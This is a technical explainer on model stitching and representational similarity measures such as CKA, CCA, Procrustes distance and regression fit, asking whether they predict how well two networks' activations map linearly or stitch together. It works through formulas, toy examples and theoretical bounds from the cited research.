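# Does representational similarity between neural networks predict how well their activations can be linearly mapped or stitched?

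## Similarity scores, linear maps and stitched networks

A representational similarity score measures how alike two neural networks are internally. Researchers compute it from the values that a layer in each network outputs for the same set of inputs. Model stitching compares two trained networks by feeding the output of one's early layers into the later layers of the other, through a small linear layer trained to translate between them, and measuring how well the combined network performs. Training that layer takes more compute than calculating a score, so a score that predicted the result would be useful. Researchers disagree about whether any score does, partly because "the result" can mean either how closely a linear map reproduces the second network's internal values or how accurate the combined network is at its task.

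### Activations and their coordinates

A neural network computes its output in a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the results to the next layer. These results are the layer's activations, one for each of its neurons. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), arranges a layer's activations in a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. A layer of 512 neurons that has processed 10,000 images gives a 10,000 by 512 matrix. This matrix is the layer's representation of those images.

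Two networks with the same architecture and training data but different random initial weights will have different activation matrices after training, and part of the difference is arbitrary. If two neurons in a layer swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. More generally, the next layer's weights can compensate for any invertible linear change of coordinates. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that if activations $X$ feed a layer with weights $W$, replacing $X$ with $XA$ and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves the result unchanged because $XAA^{-1}W = XW$.

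In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of a network modelled on AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, each from a different random start. All four reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers then matched each neuron in one copy with the neuron in another whose output correlated with it best. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of neurons had no match with a correlation above 0.5, compared with 92% in the fourth. Groups of neurons tended to span the same low-dimensional subspaces in different copies, but the individual neurons lay along different axes within them.

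### The stitched network

Because of these differences, one network cannot simply plug into another. This fails even if the two are identical apart from the order of their neurons, as Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, note. A stitching layer supplies the missing translation. Call the network that provides the early layers the source, $f$, and the network that provides the later layers the receiver, $g$. In the notation of Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, the stitched network is

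$$g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}$$

which reads from right to left. An input passes through the source's layers up to layer $i$. The stitching layer $T$ converts the resulting activations into the form that the receiver's layer $j$ would have produced, and the receiver's remaining layers turn them into a prediction. Only $T$ is new. Both networks stay frozen.

The stitching layer is usually affine, meaning it multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant. In a convolutional network, a layer's activations form a grid of image positions with a fixed number of channels at each one. The stitching layer is then a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map at every position without mixing neighbouring positions. If both layers have 64 channels, the map has 64 × 64 weights and 64 constants, or 4,160 numbers, regardless of grid size. When the two grids differ in size, Balogh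 and Jelasity first resize the source's grid by interpolation. A transformer splits its input into tokens (patches of an image or pieces of text), and the stitching layer applies the same affine map to every token.

Keeping the map this simple matters because a powerful enough stitching layer could learn the task itself and hide any mismatch between the networks. Bansal and colleagues checked for this by stitching a randomly initialised source to a trained receiver. Accuracy dropped sharply, most of all at late layers, so the affine map could not make up for an untrained source. When they let the receiver's later layers train as well, they could no longer tell a trained source from a random one.

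Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the technique in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014) and called the hybrids "Franken-CNNs". Their receiver was AlexNet, which on its own misclassified 43% of ImageNet test images. When they fed in the source's activations unchanged, the error rose above 99%. With a trained stitching layer and a similar source network also trained on ImageNet, the error was 43% at the first convolutional layer and 50% at the fifth. A source trained on MIT Places, a dataset of scene photographs, did equally well at the first layer but gave 65% error at the fifth. Lenc and Vedaldi took this as a sign that early layers are generic and later ones more specific to their task.

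### Two ways to fit the stitching layer

Lenc and Vedaldi trained the stitching layer on the classification task itself. Later authors call this task loss matching. If $\theta$ stands for the stitching layer's weights and constants, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(g_{>j}(T_\theta(f_{\le i}(x))),\, y\big)\big]$$

where $x$ is an input, $y$ its target and $\mathcal{L}$ a loss such as cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the target a low probability. The error signal travels back through the frozen receiver and changes only $\theta$. The target can be the true label, as in Balogh and Jelasity's experiments. It can also be the receiver's own output, the full list of probabilities that the unmodified receiver assigns to the classes. With true labels the stitched network learns to solve the task, and with the receiver's outputs it learns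 to imitate the receiver. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, mostly used the receiver's outputs. They tried both targets and found that the results correlated very highly.

Direct matching leaves out the task. Let $A$ be the matrix of source activations and $B$ the matrix of receiver activations for the same inputs. The stitching layer is then the solution of an ordinary least-squares problem:

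$$\min_M \|AM - B\|_F, \qquad M = A^{+}B$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and $A^{+}$ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that exists for every matrix. An extra column of ones in $A$ accounts for the constant term. For convolutional layers, every position in every image contributes one row, so a few images supply many equations, and Balogh and Jelasity used only 100 images. The fit needs no labels and doesn't use the receiver's later layers, which are needed only afterwards, to measure the stitched network's accuracy.

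Li and colleagues trained a forerunner of direct matching, a 1×1 convolution called a "mapping layer", to predict one network's activations from another's. They added an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to zero, to find out how few neurons a prediction needs. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 neurons was enough for a reasonable prediction. From the third layer on, the fits were poor, for reasons they could not fully explain. Csiszárik and colleagues attribute such failures to training that gets stuck in poor solutions. The pseudoinverse formula avoids this problem, and they also started task loss matching from its solution, which made that training more stable.

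### Relative accuracy and the stitching penalty

Two measures express how well a stitched network performs. Relative accuracy is its accuracy divided by the receiver's original accuracy. The stitching penalty, which Bansal and colleagues use, is the loss of the best stitched network minus the receiver's loss, and it is in percentage points when the loss is the error rate. In Lenc and Vedaldi's experiments, the receiver, AlexNet, had an accuracy of 57%. Stitching it to the ImageNet source at the fifth layer gave an accuracy of 50%, which is a relative accuracy of 0.88 and a penalty of 7 points. With the Places source, the relative accuracy was 0.61 and the penalty was 22 points.

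Relative accuracy can exceed 1, and the penalty can fall below zero, when the source is the better network. Both measures also depend on the direction of stitching. A layer's output can be computed from its input, but the input may not be recoverable from the output if the layer discards information. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, therefore stitch each pair in both directions and keep the lower relative accuracy.

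### The similarity scores

The scores start from the same matrices $A$ and $B$, with the mean of each column subtracted so that constant offsets do not count.

**Regression fit** is the quality of the direct-matching map, as a share of variance:

$$R^2(A \to B) = 1 - \frac{\min_M \|AM - B\|_F^2}{\|B\|_F^2}$$

A value of 1 means that the receiver's activations are an exact linear function of the source's. At 0, the best linear map does no better than predicting each neuron's mean. The score can change when the source and receiver are swapped, and it depends on which maps are allowed. Almudévar and Ortega compute it for rotations, rotations with rescaling, and all affine maps. Each wider class fits at least as well as the narrower one, so the same two layers may score low with rotations and high with affine maps.

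**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** searches for a weighted sum of source neurons and a weighted sum of receiver neurons whose values over the inputs correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the ones before, and continues until it has one pair for each of the $p$ neurons in the narrower layer. If the correlations are $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_p$, a common summary is their mean square,

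$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \rho_i^2$$

Every direction counts equally here, including directions along which the activations hardly vary and which may be mostly noise. Two variants try to correct this. Singular vector CCA, from Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, first reduces each matrix to the principal components that explain a fixed share of its variance, typically 99%, and applies CCA to what remains. Projection-weighted CCA, from Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, keeps every direction but replaces the plain average by a weighted one:

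$$\mathrm{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, a_j \rangle|$$

where $h_i$ holds the values of the $i$-th weighted sum of source neurons and $a_j$ those of source neuron $j$. A direction gets a large weight if it accounts for much of what the source's neurons do. Kornblith and colleagues showed that PWCCA is a close relative of regression. If one squares both the correlations and the inner products in the weights, the formula becomes the regression fit of the source's activations from the receiver's.

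**Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA)** compares inputs with inputs. The matrix $AA^{\mathsf T}$ contains the dot product of every pair of rows of $A$, and so records which inputs the source treats as alike. $BB^{\mathsf T}$ does the same for the receiver. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables of similarities, which simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\|B^{\mathsf T}A\|_F^2}{\|A^{\mathsf T}A\|_F\,\|B^{\mathsf T}B\|_F}$$

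CKA ranges from 0 to 1. Kornblith and colleagues rewrote it in terms of principal components, as a version of CCA that weights each pair of directions by the variance they explain in the two networks. A few high-variance directions can therefore determine the score.

**Procrustes distance** is the squared error left after the best rotation or reflection $R$ of the source's activations onto the receiver's:

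$$\min_{R^{\mathsf T}R = I} \|B - AR\|_F^2 = \|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2 - 2\|B^{\mathsf T}A\|_*$$

The last term is the sum of the singular values of $B^{\mathsf T}A$. The distance is small when the activations are similar. In effect, it measures how closely one set of activations can be matched to the other using a linear map that can rotate them but not stretch them.

The scores differ most in which changes to the activations they ignore. All of them ignore a reordering of the neurons.

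| Score | Ignores rotation and reflection | Ignores uniform rescaling | Ignores every invertible linear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression fit | yes | yes | in the source only |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | only if the retained subspace stays the same |
| PWCCA | no | yes | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no |
| Procrustes distance | yes | no, unless one normalises first | no |

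The scores can differ widely for the same pair of networks, as an invented example shows. Each network has two neurons, one for each of the same two uncorrelated signals. In the source, the first signal has variance 100 and the second has variance 1. In the receiver, the variances are swapped. Dividing the first signal by 10 and multiplying the second by 10 turns the source activations into the receiver's, so regression fit, CCA and PWCCA all equal 1. Linear CKA is 0.02. SVCCA with a 99% threshold is 0, because it keeps only the first signal in the source and only the second in the receiver.

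Which of these answers is right depends on which changes to the activations a score should ignore, and researchers disagree about that. Raghu and colleagues designed SVCCA to ignore affine changes so that it could compare different layers and networks. Kornblith and colleagues object that scale carries information, because gradient descent is sensitive to the scale of directions and networks trained from different random starts agree on their large principal components. They also found that any score that ignores all invertible linear changes gives the same value to every full-rank set of activations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. With 1,000 neurons and 800 images, for example, CCA gives a trained layer the same score as random numbers. Bansal and colleagues doubt that rotations are the natural changes to ignore, since shuffling the pixel positions of an activation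 grid counts as a rotation. The shuffle leaves CKA unchanged, although it destroys the spatial layout that the next convolutional layer depends on.

### Comparing linear-probe outputs

A newer kind of score compares the class predictions that one can read off each layer. Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, attach a linear probe to every block of layers in both networks. A linear probe is a linear classifier that learns to predict labels from one layer's activations, and its output for an input $x$ is a probability for each class. If $P_i^f(x)$ and $P_j^g(x)$ are the outputs of the probes on source block $i$ and receiver block $j$, the score is their average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence over a set $D$ of validation inputs:

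$$\Theta(i,j) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_i^f(x)\,\|\,P_j^g(x)\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

It is zero when the two probes give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities diverge. To choose where to stitch, Sanyal and colleagues divide this number by the divergence between the receiver's blocks $j$ and $j+1$. They reason that a receiver block that changes its input a lot can also tolerate more mismatch. Training all 24 probes together for one large vision transformer took only a quarter of a GPU-day.

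Unlike CKA or CCA, this score needs labels, and it reduces each layer to what a linear classifier can extract about the classes. Two layers can have matching probe outputs and differ in everything else they encode, so there is no reason to expect a low divergence to guarantee a good regression fit. Sanyal and colleagues argue that the score captures both kinds of similarity, but its formula only compares predictions.

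### Regression fit and stitched accuracy as separate targets

Csiszárik and colleagues distinguish representational similarity, which is how alike two networks' activations are, from functional similarity, which is how well one network can do its task using the other's activations. We can therefore ask separately whether a similarity score predicts regression fit, meaning how closely a linear map from the source can reproduce the receiver's activations, and whether it predicts the accuracy of the stitched network.

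Even if similarity predicts how well a linear map fits, it need not predict the accuracy of the stitched network. Least squares treats an error of a given size the same in every direction, but the receiver's later layers may be very sensitive to some directions and insensitive to others. A map that explains 95% of the variance can therefore ruin the predictions if the missing 5% lies in directions that strongly affect the receiver's output, and a map with a poor fit can preserve accuracy if its errors lie in directions that have little effect. Lenc and Vedaldi observed a similar mismatch in 2014, in a related experiment within a single network. They turned images upside down and fitted linear maps to AlexNet's activations to undo the effect. From the third convolutional layer on, the map fitted by regression reproduced the original activations more closely than the map trained on the classification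 task, but the latter gave a much lower classification error.

Regression fit is the outcome when the question is how well activations map linearly, and another candidate predictor when the question is stitched accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity use the error remaining after direct matching as a distance between activations, and the accuracy of the resulting stitched network as a functional measure.

Stitched accuracy also depends on the method used to fit the stitching layer. Direct matching fits the layer to reproduce the receiving network's own activations, so a better regression fit could plausibly mean higher accuracy. Task loss matching instead optimizes the stitched network's task performance, so the layer's output can differ from those activations. In 2021, Csiszárik and colleagues found that both CKA and regression fit fell during task loss training while the stitched network improved.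 A similarity score might therefore predict accuracy under direct matching but not under task loss matching, even for the same two networks and layers.

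## What can be proved about similarity and stitching

If a linear map turns the source's activations into exactly the receiver's, a stitching layer that applies this map gives the receiver's later layers their usual input, so the stitched network produces the receiver's own outputs. Separately trained networks rarely match exactly, however, and a nearly perfect similarity score does not guarantee that stitching will work, because of how the scores weight different directions in the activations.

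### Variance and importance

One can break a layer's activations into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance. Let $\lambda_j$ be the variance of the receiver's $j$-th component, and let $r_j^2$ be the share of it that the best linear function of the source's activations explains. Adding up the squared error component by component gives

$$R^2(A \to B) = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j\, r_j^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

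Each component therefore counts in proportion to its variance. CKA depends on variance more strongly still. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, derive a formula for kernel alignment, the general family to which CKA belongs. For linear CKA it becomes

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \mu_i\, \lambda_j\, c_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \mu_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}}$$

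where $\mu_i$ is the variance of the source's $i$-th component and $c_{ij}$ is its correlation with the receiver's $j$-th. A component that has variance $\lambda$ in both networks adds $\lambda^2$ to the numerator. Neither formula contains anything about which components the receiver's later layers use.

Suppose that the receiver's layer has two neurons, $u$ and $v$, whose values are independent and symmetric around zero. The variance of $u$ is 100, and it has nothing to do with the task. The variance of $v$ is only 1, but its sign is the correct label, and the receiver's later layers simply output that sign. Three sources give very different results:

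| Source's activations | Regression fit | CKA | Mean squared CCA | Stitched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ only | 0.990 | 0.99995 | 1 | 50% (chance) |
| $v$ only | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1 | 100% |
| $u/10$ and $10v$ | 1 | 0.020 | 1 | 100% |

For the source with only $u$, the regression fit is $100/(100+1)$ and CKA is $100^2/(100\sqrt{100^2+1^2})$. Both are close to 1, yet no function of $u$ can reveal the sign of $v$, so the stitched network does no better than chance. The source with only $v$ explains just 1% of the receiver's variance, but that 1% is all the task needs. A stitching layer that passes $v$ on and sets the other neuron to zero gives full accuracy. These accuracies are the same under direct matching and task loss matching. Procrustes distance also favours the source with only $u$. When both sets of activations are first scaled to unit size, the distance is 0.01 for $u$ and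 1.80 for $v$, out of a maximum of 2. CCA gives all three sources the same score.

The source with $u/10$ and $10v$ has the same swapped variances as the earlier example, so its CKA is close to zero even though an exact linear map exists. CKA can also be high when the linear fit is poor. If the receiver has $u$ and 1,000 other uncorrelated signals of variance 1, a source with only $u$ has a CKA of 0.95 but a regression fit of 0.09. CKA squares the variances, so the many small signals barely affect it, although together they make up 91% of the receiver's variance. Only a CKA of exactly 1 guarantees a perfect linear map, because the two networks' activations then differ at most by a rotation or reflection and a uniform change of scale.

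No formula that compares only two activation matrices can predict stitched accuracy for every receiver, because accuracy also depends on the receiver's later layers. If we keep both matrices but replace those layers with ones that output the sign of $u$, for a task in which that is the right answer, the source with only $u$ now gives 100% accuracy and the source with only $v$ gives 50%. The matrices have not changed, so neither has any score computed from them. Such a score can predict stitched accuracy only if trained receivers tend to depend on the directions it weights heavily. Csiszárik and colleagues found reason to doubt this for scores that weight directions by variance. They restricted the rank of the stitching layer, so that it could pass on only a few directions, and found that the size of a principal component did not correspond directly to how much information it carried.

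This argument does not apply to scores based on linear probes, because they use the labels. In the example, a probe on $v$ makes the same predictions as a probe on the receiver, while a probe on $u$ does no better than chance, so comparing probe outputs identifies the right source. This comparison fails when the label is not linearly decodable. If the receiver has two independent signals and the label is the sign of their product, a linear probe on the receiver can do no better than chance, and neither can a probe on pure noise. The two probes then agree perfectly, even though stitching the noise to the receiver fails.

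### Scores as averages over all possible tasks

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show which tasks CKA and CCA do take into account. Let $z$ be a target, meaning one number for each input that a linear readout should predict. They fit the best readout of $z$ from each network's activations and multiply the two lists of predictions together, input by input. The sum is large when the readouts make similar predictions. The predictions have the form $K_A z$ and $K_B z$, where $K_A$ and $K_B$ are tables of similarities between inputs, so the overlap is $z^{\mathsf T} K_A K_B z$. If the target's values have unit variance and are uncorrelated from one input to the next, the average overlap is

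$$\mathbb{E}\big[z^{\mathsf T} K_A K_B z\big] = \mathrm{Tr}(K_A K_B)$$

The penalty on the readout determines which score this becomes after normalisation. Penalising the size of the readout's weights gives linear CKA, in which high-variance neurons have an advantage because small weights on them produce a large output. Penalising the size of the output instead gives the mean squared canonical correlation, which removes this advantage.

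Both scores are thus averages over targets that look like random noise, whose values for two photographs of cats are no more related than those for a cat and a lorry. The receiver's task is a single target, and its overlap may be far from the average. Harvey and colleagues prove that, for targets of unit length, the largest and smallest possible overlaps are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\tfrac{1}{2}(K_AK_B + K_BK_A)$. In the two-neuron example, the average overlap between the receiver and the source with only $u$ is almost perfect, but the overlap for the actual label is zero. Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing networks on chosen targets, which would use information that the standard scores lack.

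They also relate these averages to Procrustes distance. Let $D^2$ be the average squared difference between the two networks' predictions, and let $d$ be the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised activations. If $K_A$ and $K_B$ each have trace 1, then

$$\frac{d^2}{\rho} \;\le\; D^2 \;\le\; \frac{4d - d^2}{\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the effective number of dimensions in which the two tables of similarities differ. A small Procrustes distance forces the average difference in predictions to be small, but the reverse need not hold. With $\rho = 100$, the Procrustes distance can have its maximum value of 2 while $D^2$ is only 0.04. Procrustes distance is therefore a stricter test than CKA, but a small value still constrains only the average over targets.

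### From mapping error to output error

A guarantee for an approximate match has to involve the receiver's later layers. Call the function that they compute $h$, and suppose that it has Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that a change in its input changes its output by at most $L$ times as much. If $a$ and $b$ are the source's and receiver's activations for the same input and $T$ is the stitching layer, then

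$$\|h(Ta) - h(b)\| \le L\,\|Ta - b\|$$

Squaring this and averaging over inputs brings in the regression fit. For the layer that direct matching finds, the average of $\|Ta-b\|^2$ is the variance that the map leaves unexplained, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h(Ta) - h(b)\|^2 \le L^2\,(1-R^2)\,V$$

where $V$ is the total variance of the receiver's activations. Insulla and colleagues turn this into a bound on performance. If $E$ is the receiver's mean squared error on the task and $E_{\text{stitch}}$ is that of the best linearly stitched network, their theorem is equivalent to

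$$\sqrt{E_{\text{stitch}}} \;\le\; \sqrt{E} + L\sqrt{(1-R^2)\,V}$$

The bound also applies to task loss matching, because the best stitching layer for the task cannot have a larger task error than the one from regression. Insulla and colleagues describe the bound in terms of kernel alignment, but it uses the unexplained variance. CKA cannot replace the unexplained variance in the bound, as the example of the receiver with 1,000 small signals shows.

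For a classifier, one can go from output error to accuracy through the gap between the two highest class scores. A change of length $\delta$ in the vector of class scores alters the difference between any two of them by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\delta$. The prediction therefore stays the same unless $\delta$ is at least the gap divided by $\sqrt{2}$. If every input has a gap of at least $m$, Markov's inequality implies that

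$$\text{share of changed predictions} \;\le\; \frac{2L^2(1-R^2)V}{m^2}$$

If the total variance is 100 and the gap is 5, guaranteeing that at most 5% of predictions change requires a regression fit of at least 0.994 when $L = 1$, and at least 0.99994 when $L = 10$. $L$ can be much larger in deep networks. The simplest way to bound it is to multiply the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch distances. For ten layers that can each double a distance, this bound is 1,024, and the unexplained share of variance would have to be below about six parts in a billion.

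Much of this looseness comes from treating every direction as the one to which the receiver is most sensitive. In the two-neuron example, suppose the later layers output $v$, so that $L = 1$. For the source with only $u$, the bound on the typical output error is 1, and the actual error is also 1, which is as large as the output. For the source with only $v$, the bound is 10 and the actual error is 0. The bound is correct in both cases, but choosing the source with the lower bound would mean choosing the one that fails.

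A more accurate estimate uses the receiver's Jacobian $J$, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each activation. If the mapping error $e = Ta - b$ is small, the output error is approximately $Je$. Errors in directions that $J$ maps to zero add nothing to this estimate, so it ranks the two sources correctly. However, it requires access to the receiver's later layers, and it fails when errors are large enough to produce activations unlike those the layers normally receive. Experiments must then measure how much errors grow as they pass through the frozen layers.

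Insulla and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the stitched network's error. Suppose that the source's later layers could, with the right weights, compute anything that a stitching layer followed by the receiver's later layers can. Then the stitched network's error is at least that of the best network with the source's early layers. Together with the upper bound, this means that two layers at a similar depth can match closely only if the best networks built on them perform about equally well. How close their performance must be again depends on $L$.

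Similarity between the networks is irrelevant to stitching at the last hidden layer, provided the receiver's remaining weights meet a rank condition. The rest of the receiver is then a single linear layer with weights $W$, and the stitching layer $S$ is also linear, so the two combine into one linear readout, $WS$. Insulla and colleagues conclude that the best stitched network has exactly the error of the best linear readout from the source. They prove this for squared error, but it holds for any loss because the two sets of possible networks are the same. Under task loss matching, stitching at this layer therefore amounts to training a linear probe on the source. The lemma does not state the rank condition, which is that $W$ must have full row rank so that $WS$ can be any matrix of the right size. A ten-class classifier with 512 neurons in its last hidden layer will normally meet this condition,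 but a 1,000-class classifier with 512 neurons cannot, so the receiver restricts what the stitched network can compute.

### Stitching as usable information

Almudévar and Ortega approach the problem through usable information, which counts only the information that a limited class of predictors can extract. For a class $\mathcal{V}$, the usable uncertainty about a label $Y$ given activations $Z$ is the lowest cross-entropy loss that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve. The usable conditional information $I_{\mathcal V}(Z_2 \to Y \mid Z_1)$ is how much this loss falls when $Z_2$ becomes available in addition to $Z_1$. Let $Z_1$ be the source's activations and $Z_2$ the receiver's, and let $\mathcal{V}$ contain only the receiver's later layers $h$, with or without a permitted stitching layer $s$ in front. Almudévar and Ortega prove that

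$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z_2 \to Y \mid Z_1) = \max\Big(0,\; \min_{s}\mathrm{CE}(h \circ s) - \mathrm{CE}(h)\Big)$$

where $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss. The right-hand side is the stitching penalty, with negative values set to zero. The identity is true, but it follows almost directly from the choice of $\mathcal{V}$, whose members can use the source's activations or the receiver's but never combine them. It explains what the penalty means in terms of information. It doesn't make the penalty any easier to predict from the two activation matrices.

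A second theorem places no limits on the stitching layer and assumes that the receiver makes the best possible use of its own activations. It states that the source stitches perfectly if and only if the receiver's activations contain no information about the label beyond what the source's contain. The "if" direction is sound, because a sufficiently powerful stitching layer can match the receiver's performance when the source's activations have all the relevant information. The "only if" direction is unsound. Its proof shows that the label is no more uncertain given the source's activations than given the receiver's, but this does not imply that the receiver's activations contain no additional information about the label.

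Two networks can be stitched in both directions with no loss of accuracy even though they use different information. Suppose that a label takes two equally likely values and that each image contains two cues, each of which agrees with the label 90% of the time, with independent errors. The source uses one cue and the receiver uses the other. A stitching layer can pass on the source's cue in place of the receiver's, and the stitched network is 90% accurate, just like the receiver. The same works in reverse. Yet the cues disagree on 18% of images, and the receiver's cue would add 0.21 bits of information about the label to the 0.53 bits that the source's cue gives.

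A symmetric score cannot fully predict stitching, because stitching depends on direction. CKA, Procrustes distance and the mean squared canonical correlation give the same value whichever network is the source, so they cannot reflect cases where stitching works in one direction but fails in the other. Regression fit can, because one can compute it in each direction. Almudévar and Ortega take the lower of the two values, as they do for relative accuracy.

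Their main theorem about similarity is that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. Representational similarity here means that permitted maps convert each network's activations into the other's without loss. Sufficiency follows from the exact-match argument. If $Z_2 = \psi(Z_1)$ for a permitted map $\psi$, then $h(\psi(Z_1)) = h(Z_2)$ for every input, whatever the task. This needs no assumption about which directions matter, because there is no error in any direction. The source with only $v$ shows that similarity is not necessary, since it gives full accuracy with a regression fit of 0.01.

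The theorem applies only when the fit is exact. It does not bound the loss in accuracy when the regression fit is 0.99 or 0.999, and no such bound exists without further assumptions. The source with only $u$ has a fit of 0.990 in one direction and 1 in the other, yet its stitched accuracy is at chance. Raising the variance of $u$ can bring the fit as close to 1 as one likes without changing the accuracy. An approximate version of the theorem would need to limit the receiver's sensitivity, as the Lipschitz bound does. Almudévar and Ortega found that high fits usually accompanied high relative accuracy in their experiments, but that is a fact about the networks they trained and does not follow from the theorem.

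Almudévar and Ortega also argue that two networks which are functionally similar on a detailed task must be similar on any coarser version of it, such as telling animals from vehicles instead of cats from dogs. This is right if "similar" means that the two sets of activations have identical information about the detailed label. For limited stitching layers, their proof infers equal average loss on the coarse task from equal average loss on the detailed one, which does not follow. One network might confuse cats with dogs as often as another confuses cats with lorries. Their losses on the detailed task could be equal, but only the second network's mistakes would still be mistakes on the coarse task.

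### Rescalings that leave the function unchanged

Variance is an unreliable guide to importance, in part because it is somewhat arbitrary. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ makes its activations $c$ times larger without changing the network's outputs.

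This is enough to ruin CKA. Take two identical copies of a network with two uncorrelated neurons of variance 1 in some layer. Multiply the activations of one neuron by $c$ in the first copy, and those of the other neuron by $c$ in the second copy, with the matching changes to the outgoing weights. The copies still compute the same function, but their CKA is now

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{2c^2}{c^4 + 1}$$

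This is 1 for $c = 1$ and tends to zero as $c$ grows. An affine stitching layer can undo the rescaling completely, so stitched accuracy does not change.

Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough*, applied such rescalings to ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet, all pretrained on ImageNet. Rescaling leaves the network's function unchanged, so a measure of functional similarity should give a perfect score when comparing the original and rescaled networks. None of the eight similarity measures that returned a value did so. Armenta notes that CCA and PWCCA would have given a perfect score. When an invertible linear map connects two sets of activations, all the canonical correlations are 1, and so is any weighted average of them. Armenta proposes instead comparing the linear function that a ReLU network computes near each input. Rescaling does not affect this function, but it describes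 the whole network and so cannot show which hidden layers will stitch.

Rescaling a neuron in the source does not change the regression fit, but rescaling one in the receiver can. In the two-neuron example, suppose we multiply $v$ by 100 in the receiver and divide the next layer's weights on it by 100, which leaves every network's outputs unchanged. The fit from the source with only $u$ falls from 0.990 to 0.010, and the fit from the source with only $v$ rises from 0.010 to 0.990. CKA swaps in the same way, between 0.99995 and 0.010. The stitched accuracies stay at 50% for the $u$ source and 100% for the $v$ source, under both direct matching and task loss matching. Both similarity scores are therefore higher for the source that stitches worse before the rescaling, and higher for the one that stitches better after it.

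Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, states the general principle that a statistic meant to describe a model's function must have the same value for every version of the model that computes that function. Karasan studied language models, where one can rotate the hidden coordinates and absorb the rotation into the neighbouring weights. In one controlled comparison, rotations left the models' outputs unchanged but, for 1,141 of 1,200 texts, changed the number of principal components to keep according to parallel analysis, a standard selection method. Whether a score meets Karasan's criterion depends on which function-preserving changes the architecture allows. CKA meets it for rotations, which do not affect CKA, but not for unequal rescaling of neurons.

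These arguments prove that a mismatch between score and function is possible, but they don't show that it is common. Neurons aren't rescaled at random after ordinary training, and gradient descent from a standard initialisation may well produce similar scales each time, which is part of Kornblith and colleagues' case for taking scale into account. If so, variance could still be a useful sign of importance in practice.

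### Networks with nearly the same outputs

One might hope that networks which behave alike must have activations that map linearly onto each other. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, examine this for the last hidden layer of models that calculate probabilities as

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^{\mathsf T} g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^{\mathsf T} g(y')\big)}$$

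Here $f(x)$ holds the activations for input $x$, and $g(y)$ is a vector of weights for output $y$. Most classifiers and language models have this form. A known result is that if two such models give identical probabilities for every input and output, then their activations satisfy $f(x) = Af'(x)$ for some invertible matrix $A$. The regression fit is then exactly 1. Such results are called identifiability theorems because they establish how far a model's behaviour determines its internal values.

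The theorem requires the activations and the weight vectors to vary in every direction, which is possible only if the network has more outputs than the layer has neurons. GPT-2 easily meets this condition, with about 50,000 tokens and activations of at most a few thousand dimensions, but a ten-class image classifier with 512 neurons in the layer does not.

Nielsen and colleagues then prove that nearly identical output probabilities do not guarantee similar activations. In their construction, each class has a cluster of activations that points towards its weight vector. A second model has the same clusters in a different order, with its weight vectors reordered to match. Both models give the correct class the highest probability, and lengthening the weight vectors raises that probability. In a simulation, as this length rises from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models' outputs falls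 from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between their activations never exceeds 0.001.

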